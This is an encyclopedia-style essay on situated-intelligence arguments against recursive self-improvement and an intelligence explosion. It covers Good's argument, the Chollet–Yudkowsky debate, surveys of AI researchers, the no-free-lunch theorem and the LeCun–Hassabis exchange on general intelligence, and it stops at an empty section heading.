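# Situated-intelligence arguments against recursive self-improvement in AI

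## What an intelligence explosion is, and the researchers who doubt it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI, each gain speeding the next, until machine capability far exceeds the human level in a short time. The idea dates from the 1960s. Several well-known machine learning researchers reject it, or reject the forecasts that lead up to it, because they hold a situated view of intelligence. On this view, intelligence belongs to a mind together with its environment, body and culture, and improving the mind alone cannot raise it without limit.

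Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of examples or score well on practice tasks. Training uses computing power, the amount of calculation that chips can do. Researchers compare finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. Some combine many benchmark results into a capabilities index, a single score for each model.

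### Good's argument and the seed AI

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. His argument has four steps, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
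2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors can do the same again, and there follows an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault, since a machine that beats people at everything beats them at engineering. Good thought that step 4 followed "unquestionably", but it moves from what the machine can do to how fast it can do it. A machine able to build a better machine might need a month or a century to do it, and the improvement might be large or tiny. If the first redesign added one unit of ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, the machines would go on improving forever, but their total gain would never reach two units.

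Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, lowered the starting point for an intelligence explosion. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he dates his term "seed AI" to 1998 and roughly accepts Chollet's summary of it. In that summary, a seed AI has general problem-solving ability only slightly above the human level. It designs a better AI, which does the same, and the process soon produces systems orders of magnitude more capable than humans. By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred the term "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows as it receives more resources and further optimisation, with self-improvement as just one input. His example was the steep rise in the strength of Go-playing programs, which had happened without a seed AI.

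*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives some reference points for how fast growth must be to count as an explosion. Intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. Most writers on the subject mean something faster still. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and has grown a thousandfold before month 18. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, also notes that the growth has to last, because many quantities rise steeply for a time and then slow down. World population, for example, grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection he cites has it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

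### Three claims that share one name

In its broadest technical sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more. People who say it is coming or has arrived may be making any of three claims.

The mildest claim is that AI assists human researchers. Anthropic made this kind of claim when it reported that its Claude models had written 80% of the code it merged. People at Anthropic could still have chosen what to build and judged whether it worked.

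A stronger claim is that AI does the research alone. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and arranged their expectations into three stages: tools that speed up each researcher, then systems that handle pieces of a project under human direction, then a "full loop" in which AI systems carry out complete research cycles independently.

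An intelligence explosion depends on each generation of AI arriving faster than the last. Autonomous research does not guarantee this, because a laboratory with no human staff could slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the one before. Progress could also speed up without autonomy, since human researchers with good tools and a growing supply of chips might shorten the gap between models for years. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a definition that combined pace and autonomy: AI develops better AI, faster each time, and past some point the process needs no people. A researcher can agree that AI will help build AI without agreeing that progress will keep speeding up or that people will become unnecessary.

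François Chollet, a prominent critic of the explosion idea, used "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. He wrote that most systems improve themselves recursively, and gave as examples robots that make better robots and money that earns more money. Yudkowsky replied that the world is full of self-improvement by this definition, but that feedback loops, including the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, still differ enormously in speed.

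### Who holds the situated view

Chollet, a software engineer, created Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks. He argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, and in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In the podcast clip *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, from AI Podcast Clips, he complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation, like the height of a building. He thinks it emerges from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment. In the passages of his essay that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet allows that civilisation may one day produce artificial brains more intelligent than any single human being. He denies only that such brains would then rapidly become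 more intelligent by themselves.

Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who works on running large models with less hardware, also argues against an explosion, but on different grounds. He argues that computation is physical and that further gains from chips are becoming too expensive to sustain a runaway loop. His 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, extends his conclusion to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

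Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and a pioneer of neural networks for recognising images, is harder to place. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) gives his opinion that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger, but someone could share that opinion while expecting very fast progress. His scientific argument is that models trained mainly on text lack the grasp of the physical world that animals get by perceiving and acting. He thinks human-level AI will need other designs and will come gradually.

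Melanie Mitchell and Rodney Brooks mostly dispute the timing of general AI. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies how people and machines form analogies and abstract concepts. Her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* lists four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, including the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Brooks is a roboticist who ran the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He built his early robots to respond directly to their surroundings, without a central model of the world, and he has spent much of the past decade criticising forecasts that general AI will arrive soon.

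If Mitchell and Brooks are right, the self-improvement loop starts later than enthusiasts expect, but a later start doesn't determine how fast the loop would run. Thorstad, by contrast, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human general intelligence, and doubts only the growth that is supposed to follow. His doubts don't depend on claims about bodies or culture, so they would stand even if the situated view were false.

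### The argument in premises

None of the five has published the argument in exactly this form, but Chollet's essay comes close, and the others support individual premises.

1. How intelligent a system is depends on its situation: its environment, its body, the culture around it and the problems it meets.
2. That situation changes slowly.
3. So improving the mind alone soon stops paying, because the parts left unimproved hold the whole back.
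4. So an AI system that redesigns itself will not set off an intelligence explosion.

Chollet compares trying to raise intelligence by tuning a brain to trying to raise a factory line's output by speeding up its conveyor belt. On the podcast, he said that improving one part of an interdependent system always leads to a new bottleneck elsewhere.

Yudkowsky does not dispute premise 1 in its plain form. He knows of no major proponent, himself and Bostrom included, who has claimed that problem-solving can go on independently of an environment. What he denies is that much follows from it. Chimpanzees also live in an environment that shapes and limits them, and this did not prevent human beings from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. (Chollet gives premise 1 a more abstract defence as well, from the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no search or learning method beats any other when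 averaged over all possible problems.)

Premise 2 is a factual claim, and its truth probably varies with the kind of work. An AI system that designs drugs has to wait for cells to grow, but one that writes software works in an environment that is mostly software, which it might be able to change within hours.

The argument's serious weakness is the word "soon" in premise 3. The sentence Yudkowsky quotes from the essay says that nobody can "arbitrarily increase" an agent's intelligence merely by tuning its brain. If true, this shows that a limit exists, but an intelligence explosion, as its proponents describe it, only has to go far beyond the human level before it stops. Yudkowsky calls the mistaken inference "bounded, therefore harmless" and gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but which nobody would survive in a fireproof suit. He applies the same point to learning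 from experience. Any mind needs some experience to turn general ability into skill at a particular problem, but whether gathering enough takes three decades or three days remains an open question.

Suppose that a fraction *s* of the time AI research takes is spent on things a better mind cannot speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. Then even an infinitely fast mind can speed up research by a factor of at most 1/*s*. If *s* is one half, research can at most double in speed. If *s* is one fiftieth, it can become up to fifty times faster, enough to fit half a century of research at the old pace into a year. The situated theorist is right that a bottleneck exists in both cases, but only the first rules out a dramatic speedup. Yudkowsky considered a similar case and guessed that if somebody ran AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster and let them use ordinary computers,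 progress might speed up only fiftyfold. He had no data to support that number, and Chollet gave no data to support a smaller one.

The objection shows that "no explosion" does not follow from "a limit exists", but it does not show that the limit is far away. Yudkowsky says he is judging Chollet's particular arguments, not making the full case for an explosion. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict one. Growth that stays very fast over several orders of magnitude would be extraordinary, he argues, so they owe strong evidence, and a low probability is reasonable until they produce it. He adds that his reasons for doubt do not make an explosion physically impossible. A sceptic can conclude without premise 3 that nobody has made the case for an explosion, but defending the word "impossibility" in Chollet's title requires premise 3, with a number in place of "soon".

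Chollet also makes an argument that does not depend on the premises above. He holds that science is a self-improving system whose progress has been roughly linear, despite ever more people and better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent decades but blames human institutions, and he cites the exponential growth of world economic output as a counterexample to the general rule that self-improving systems progress roughly linearly.

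### What surveys of AI researchers have found

Some researchers near the centre of the field now defend explosion scenarios or study them with concern. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) was co-written by Chan, Winter and others, including the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. These co-authors are not a representative sample, though, and several groups have tried to find out what researchers in general believe.

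Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached roughly human-level intelligence. Thirty years would be slow for an intelligence explosion, so this answer fits slow growth about as well as fast growth.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to every researcher who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. Some respondents judged how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. Twelve per cent called it quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Overall, 29% leaned towards the argument and 50% against it.

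AI Impacts, the research group behind this series of surveys, repeated the question in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, 15% of those invited. Of these, 299 rated how likely it was that the following argument is "broadly correct". If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and within less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". The median answer was in the 41% to 60% band, as it had been in 2016 and 2022.

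Other respondents gave probabilities for outcomes after the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after | 10% | 10% | 10% |
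| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The typical respondent thus gave an abrupt explosion a one-in-five or one-in-ten chance, but thought the argument for one was about as likely to be right as wrong. Part of the difference comes from the wording. The argument is only that the loop "could" produce the speed-up, and it assumes that AI already does nearly all the research, a level of autonomy that many sceptics dispute. Wording affects these answers a great deal. In the 2023 round, respondents answered two questions that were nearly the same. They gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and even odds that every occupation would be automated by 2116.

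A newer round, from December 2024, has 1,580 usable responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier again, to 2042. An earlier date brings forward the start of any self-improvement loop, but it doesn't change estimates of what the loop would do. The response rate was 10%, and the surveyors think staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

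Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to be interviewed and spoke to 25 in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 mention computing power as a limit. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff attributed the difference to their first-hand experience of rapid progress, and sceptics attributed it to investors who reward exaggeration. The sample was not random. Seven participants came from a literature search on the topic and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who had already thought hard about an explosion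 were bound to be over-represented.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews, a trade publication, ran in October 2026. The poll defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. About 26% said this already exists, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. The poll is small and its sampling is loose. Many of the 26% were most likely thinking of AI as an assistant, since they can hardly have meant that AI research already runs without people.

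## Whether general intelligence exists

Chollet supports the first premise of the situated argument, that intelligence depends on its situation, with the stronger claim that general intelligence does not exist. If he is right, a self-improving AI would have no single ability to improve. It could only get better at the particular problems it is suited to, and could not surpass people at everything.

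### Two versions of the claim

In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes in his reply for MIRI, Chollet calls it a known fact that general intelligence does not exist, and cites the no-free-lunch theorem as proof. He gives the AI systems of 2017 as examples, since each did one narrow thing, such as playing Go or sorting pictures into 10,000 known categories. He also says that an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human is good at being human.

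*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, argues that humans are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists. Evolution shaped people to survive in the physical world, so they find walking and seeing easy and chess hard. The reverse is true for computers, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. He is good at chess only by human standards, because it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. Many animals also have abilities that people lack, such as finding their way by echo. According to the paper, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

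Believers in an intelligence explosion accept most of these facts. Bostrom, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, notes that bats interpret sonar better than people, calculators do arithmetic better and chess programs play chess better. He regards these abilities as narrow, and thinks machines with broader abilities raise separate and deeper issues. The dispute is over whether a broader ability is anything more than a longer list of narrow skills.

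### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied methods that search for the best of many candidate solutions. A problem, in their sense, is a function *f* that gives each of finitely many candidates one of finitely many costs. A search method tries a candidate, learns its cost, and uses everything it has seen so far to choose the next one. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂, and any number of tries *m*, they proved that

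Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

where *d* is the list of costs that a method finds in its *m* tries, and the sum Σ runs over every possible function *f*. If every possible problem counts equally, then, both methods produce any given list of results equally often. No way of scoring those lists can separate the two methods on average, even if one of them is blind random search. A method that beats random search on some problems must lose to it on others, and the gains and losses cancel.

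The theorem also restricts what counts as performance. Wolpert and Macready counted only the number of different candidates a method tries and ignored running time. A machine that works a thousand times faster than another but tries the same candidates in the same order gets the same score.

Wolpert had proved a companion result for learning from examples the year before. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learning method correctly classifies an average of 50% of unseen cases across all yes/no classification problems.

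The smallest case of the learning result has two inputs, A and B, each with the output yes or no. There are four possible functions: yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no, with A's output written first. A guesser sees the output at A and has to predict the output at B. Suppose A's output is yes. Only yes–yes and yes–no remain, and if all four functions were equally likely at the start, any guess about B has a 50% chance of being right.

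Now suppose the world tends to be regular, so that the two constant functions, yes–yes and no–no, have probability 0.4 each, and the other two have 0.1 each. Only four strategies are possible.

| Guess for B | Right on | Accuracy, all functions equally likely | Accuracy, constant functions favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A | yes–yes, no–no | 50% | 80% |
| Opposite of A | yes–no, no–yes | 50% | 20% |
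| Always yes | yes–yes, no–yes | 50% | 50% |
| Always no | yes–no, no–no | 50% | 50% |

Every strategy is right on exactly two functions out of four, so the theorem holds in both columns. But "same as A" is right on the two functions that come up most often in the second world, and it pays for its success with failures on functions that seldom occur. A guesser who lives in that world has no reason to care about the average over all four. (Nor can any guesser there do better than 80%, however intelligent, because the rest is chance.)

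### Why the theorem says little about the real world

Wolpert and Macready themselves said it was "certainly true" that the problems practitioners face are not spread evenly over all possibilities. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes a sharper version of the search theorem. Given a set of equally likely problems, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under shuffling, meaning that reassigning the same scores to different candidates always produces another problem in the set. A set made up only of problems in which neighbouring candidates have similar scores is not closed, since shuffling the scores can destroy that similarity. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed under shuffling.

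Goldblum and colleagues measured the regularity of real data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all possible data are incompressible, since at most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself, but real datasets turned out to be highly compressible. The researchers also rearranged tables of data on airline delays and web page clicks as pictures and fed them to neural networks designed for recognising images. The networks learned patterns that carried over to new cases, although the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and so did untrained networks of the same design. The researchers concluded that many fields have structure in common, so a single flexible learner with a preference for simple patterns can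 work in all of them.

Wolpert (2020) disputes the quick version of this reply in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* He points out that knowing the world is uneven does not tell anyone which method to use. In the four-function case, a guesser who knows that some functions are more likely than others, but not which ones, still cannot choose between "same as A" and "opposite of A". Wolpert thinks arguments from simplicity assume a particular kind of world and then show that some methods do well in it.

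In his example, one scientist always picks the method with the best record on data held back for testing, and another always picks the one with the worst record. The two do equally well on average over all possible problems. Most people would still prefer the first scientist, but that preference rests on an assumption about the world that no one has formalised. David Hume raised the same difficulty about learning from experience in the eighteenth century.

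This keeps the theorem valid as mathematics but weakens it as an argument against machines, because it applies equally to human scientists. An AI system can make the same assumption they do. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, part of an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, argues that the brain is a physical system, so no theorem of this kind can forbid a physical system from working at least as well as the brain does. In a remark about Chollet's essay that Yudkowsky quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson more bluntly called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

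An online explainer, *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, illustrates how much the theorem allows. It describes a hypothetical AI equivalent to the whole world's research workforce, with every member thinking a thousand times faster and able to copy themselves at will. This system would still do no better than chance at predicting random dice rolls, which is all the theorem requires.

Chollet can still make the modest claim that any mind, human or artificial, needs either priors (knowledge built in before it meets a task) or experience that fits the world it works in. This supports the premise that intelligence depends on its situation, but not the premise that improving the mind soon stops producing gains.

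### Generality as a matter of degree

Yudkowsky argues that some ways of predicting are plainly more general than others, even if none is perfectly general. He compares four predictors of a sequence of coin flips.

The narrowest predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It does as well as possible on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, and badly on most other coins.

Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. Before any flips, this is one half. After four heads and no tails, the probability of tails is one in six. With the 73% coin, the rule settles close to the right answer after a couple of hundred flips, and it would have done equally well with a 7% coin. The rule follows from assuming that every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand. For two flips, this assumption gives heads–heads and tails–tails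 a probability of one third each and the two mixed results one sixth each, which is a milder form of the uneven world in the table above.

Humans are even more general than Laplace's rule. When a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate approaches a one-third chance of heads on every flip. A person soon sees the pattern and predicts each flip almost with certainty.

Solomonoff induction is the extreme case, a mathematical ideal that considers every sequence a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It can learn any pattern that has a short description, but it is uncomputable, so no real computer can run it.

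Predictors of coin flips can be ordered by how general they are. None of them has to do much worse than chance if the coin is fair, so the more general ones give up very little. Yudkowsky uses this ordering to answer Chollet's claim that a problem-solving method makes sense only relative to a specific problem, because some problems contain others. His example from outside mathematics is the Moon, where people can walk and octopuses can't, although natural selection prepared neither for it.

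The ordering is weaker as evidence for an intelligence explosion. It places people below an ideal that nobody can build, which shows that there is room above them in principle, but not how hard each step upwards would be. Solomonoff induction is general because it has unlimited computation. A real machine needs chips, time and data to become more general, and a sceptic can accept the whole ordering and still think that the next step beyond people would take a great deal of all three.

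### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

The same disagreement became public in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He again used chess as an example, arguing that playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves and that human brains have too little memory to do this.

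Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, a concept from the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, means acting well in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis used general intelligence to mean the capacity to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He granted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree, but argued that human brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.

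Goldfeder and colleagues answered in their 2026 paper that people are neither universal nor general. They doubted that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argued that even if they are, finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

Neither argument is convincing. The Turing machine comparison sets too low a standard for generality, since a 1980s home computer could also run any program if it had unlimited memory and time, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. The sliver argument, like the no-free-lunch theorem, sets too high a standard because it counts functions that have no pattern to learn. A function that answers yes or no to every combination of 20 yes/no inputs has about a million answers to specify, and the number of such functions has more than 315,000 digits. Nearly all of them are random lists, and being unable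 to learn them is no handicap in medicine or engineering.

Hassabis also made a better argument. He wrote that it was amazing people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence about how far human ability extends beyond the tasks that shaped it. LeCun's side can reply that people can do these new tasks without being very good at them, and chess supports that reply.

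The two men disagree less about the state of the technology than about the concept of general intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in January both said existing large language models fell short of human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said they were "nowhere near" it. The Decoder later reported that he nonetheless thinks AGI is possible within five years.

### Specialists and the self-improvement loop

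Goldfeder and colleagues reject general intelligence as a goal and propose another. They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether the machine must already perform tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything important, or only what people can do. They consider a definition that covers everything computable unachievable, and they argue that one based on human abilities should not be called "general". They criticize even Chollet's 2019 definition for calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense", which they regard as a contradiction.

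Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's position, but they reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence.

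The main argument for specialists is that resources are limited. If a finite amount of energy is spread over infinitely many tasks, each receives almost none. Neural networks that learn several tasks at once sometimes perform worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made its advance by concentrating on that one problem. The co-authors think an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry is very unlikely to match a specialist at predicting protein shapes.

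The energy argument is sound for an infinite list of unrelated tasks, but Goldblum and colleagues found that real tasks are often related. When they are, learning one makes another easier to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this when tasks share an underlying structure. They add that some broadly capable models work by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. They may well be right about those models, but this routing makes little difference to what the whole system can do. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply to Chollet that it hardly matters whether one imagines a hundred agents or a single one, provided that they act coherently from the outside.

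The relevant skill for an intelligence explosion is AI research. People do AI research, so a machine that met LeCun's own definition could learn to do it better than they do. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay, joked that a recursively self-improving AI would be "highly specialized" in the problem of being one. A system that was superhuman at designing AI and hopeless at everything else would be a specialist, but it could still start the self-improvement loop.

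LeCun's chess example also gives some support to the other side. If people are poor at chess because their ancestors' survival never depended on it, they are probably far from the best possible designers of neural networks for the same reason, which would leave a machine plenty of room to surpass them. The comparison is limited, though, because chess has exact rules and a computer can quickly play millions of games against itself. Testing a new idea in AI research may take a large and expensive experiment, and somebody has to judge which ideas deserve one.

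Specialisation would prevent recursive self-improvement only if human skill at AI research depended on something unique to people that a machine could neither acquire nor replace. The no-free-lunch theorem does not identify such a thing. Chollet's candidates are the human body and human culture, and he illustrates the role of the body by imagining a human brain transplanted into an octopus.

Wolpert and Macready do give sceptics one practical warning, that a method's good results on a few sample problems don't guarantee good results elsewhere. An AI system's high scores on short, checkable research exercises are therefore weak evidence that it can do the rest of AI research, until someone shows that the two kinds of work have enough in common.

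## Environment and body as limits on intelligence

Chollet's octopus example mixes two claims. The environmental claim is that a mind can do only what its surroundings give it the chance to do, so a brilliant person who never meets a hard problem achieves nothing brilliant. The embodiment claim is that thinking itself depends on a body that senses and acts. Either claim could be true without the other, since a program that thinks without a body might still run short of problems or equipment, and a creature that needs its body to think might have plenty of opportunities.

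If the environmental claim is right, it limits recursive self-improvement, because a better mind soon has to wait for something outside itself, whatever it is working on. The embodiment claim matters to recursive self-improvement only if AI research requires a body.

### The factory line

Chollet compares the brain to a conveyor belt to argue that bottlenecks limit intelligence. Suppose a factory line can cut 100 items an hour, paint 60 and pack 80. It produces 60 items an hour however fast the belt runs between stations. Doubling the painting speed raises output only to 80, because packing now limits it. Chollet thinks the same holds for intelligence, which can grow only if brain, body and environment develop together. In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that people can accelerate any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real,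 but he doesn't expect the result to be an explosion.

The comparison works only if the brain is not itself the bottleneck. Chollet asserts that it isn't, writing that the environment currently holds human intelligence back and that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, calls the second claim startling. He guesses that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would accelerate AI progress by at most a factor of five, while speeding up the researchers themselves would accelerate it fiftyfold. If he is even roughly right, thinking is the main bottleneck in AI research.

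A factory owner can also replace a slow station or find a way around it. Yudkowsky points out that people do this constantly, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when some medieval resource ran short. Chollet can answer that each workaround takes time. Whether progress is steady, as he expects, or explosive depends on how long the workarounds take, which the factory comparison does not show.

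### People with very high IQs

Chollet's main evidence that the environment is the bottleneck is the lives of exceptional people. He argues that if the brain decided everything, people with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, but most of them live fairly ordinary lives. His example in AI Podcast Clips is Einstein, who was a patent clerk before a great problem and a great mind met at the right time. Chollet suspects that many people alive today are as clever as Einstein was in the patent office and will never show it.

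Scott Aaronson responds by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who agreed with parts of the essay, concedes more. He thinks the individuals who changed history seldom did it by intelligence alone, and he mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy who spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs. But Barak expects that scientific discovery would accelerate if somebody could simulate average people in greater numbers and at higher speed.

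Yudkowsky objects that humans differ too little from one another to settle the question. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Genetics also makes it very unlikely that one person is born with a complex mental ability that others lack. Suppose such an ability needs ten genes, each of which half the population carries. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so the complete ability would appear too rarely for natural selection to favour its parts. Complex abilities therefore tend to be shared by a whole species, whose members differ in details. Comparing a genius with an average person is like comparing two cars of the same model, which reveals little about what a different engine could do.

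This defeats the inference from "geniuses don't take over the world" to "no mind could", but it does not establish that a larger or faster mind would achieve vastly more. Chollet has since given a reason to think people are already close to a ceiling. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as a ratio with an upper bound, and says that raising it is like making a ball rounder, where further work hardly changes a ball that is already nearly a sphere. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, but thinks the post is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right, the bound applies only to how well a mind uses its experience. A developer could still run a mind near the bound a thousand times faster, or make a million copies of it, and Barak's remark about populations would apply.

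### The chimpanzee's version of the argument

Yudkowsky tests several of Chollet's arguments by putting chimpanzees in the place of people. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, so by the same reasoning no human could walk on the Moon. Chollet writes that software is one cog in a larger process of people's economies and lives, and that this sets a hard limit on how useful software can be. Yudkowsky replies that a chimpanzee is also one cog in its forest's ecology, and that a sceptical chimpanzee could have asked how any "superchimp" would expand its economy faster than the forest produces food. Chollet also argues that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky answers that if this were a serious obstacle, it should have kept humans from far outstripping chimpanzees.

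The general form of Chollet's reasoning would have ruled out human beings, so the chimpanzee reply succeeds against it. The reply is much less informative about speed. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, by Barak's figure, and had no writing for more than nine tenths of that time. Chollet notes that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Most of the enormous gap between people and chimpanzees opened long after the human brain had reached its present size.

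In response, Yudkowsky grants that people may be able to take opportunities only in order, with each advance making the next one possible, but he asks why a more powerful mind could not work through the sequence much faster. Chollet's example does not rule this out, since everyone in it thinks at human speed.

### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet doubts that a newly made human brain, placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use eight arms or survive for more than a few days. Human brains, he writes, come with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. For example, a reflex keeps the view steady by turning the eyes to compensate when the head moves.

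Whether the brain would adapt is an open empirical question, as Yudkowsky says, and he uses his coin predictors to illustrate two possibilities. The motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, could resemble the rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Or it could resemble Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 0.73, since (72 + 1)/(98 + 2) = 0.73, but can change its estimate. With a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, that estimate would typically fall to about 13% after 1,000 more flips and below 8% after 10,000. If the motor cortex learns this way, a built-in expectation of hands would slow the brain's adaptation but not prevent it.

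People can also make up for unsuitable instincts by thinking. They drive cars and fly aircraft, though evolution never prepared them to, and Yudkowsky expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot. They could also write a machine learning program to control its arms, and he considers writing such a program the closest parallel to what a seed AI would do.

In Chollet's thought experiment, a human brain is poorly suited to an octopus's body because evolution fitted it to a human one. Developers, however, can train an AI system in the setting where it will work. Machine learning systems often fail when conditions differ from those of their training, so the example is a fair warning about moving a system between settings. It applies less to a system that stays on computers and works on software.

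### Self-play and the problems that resemble Go

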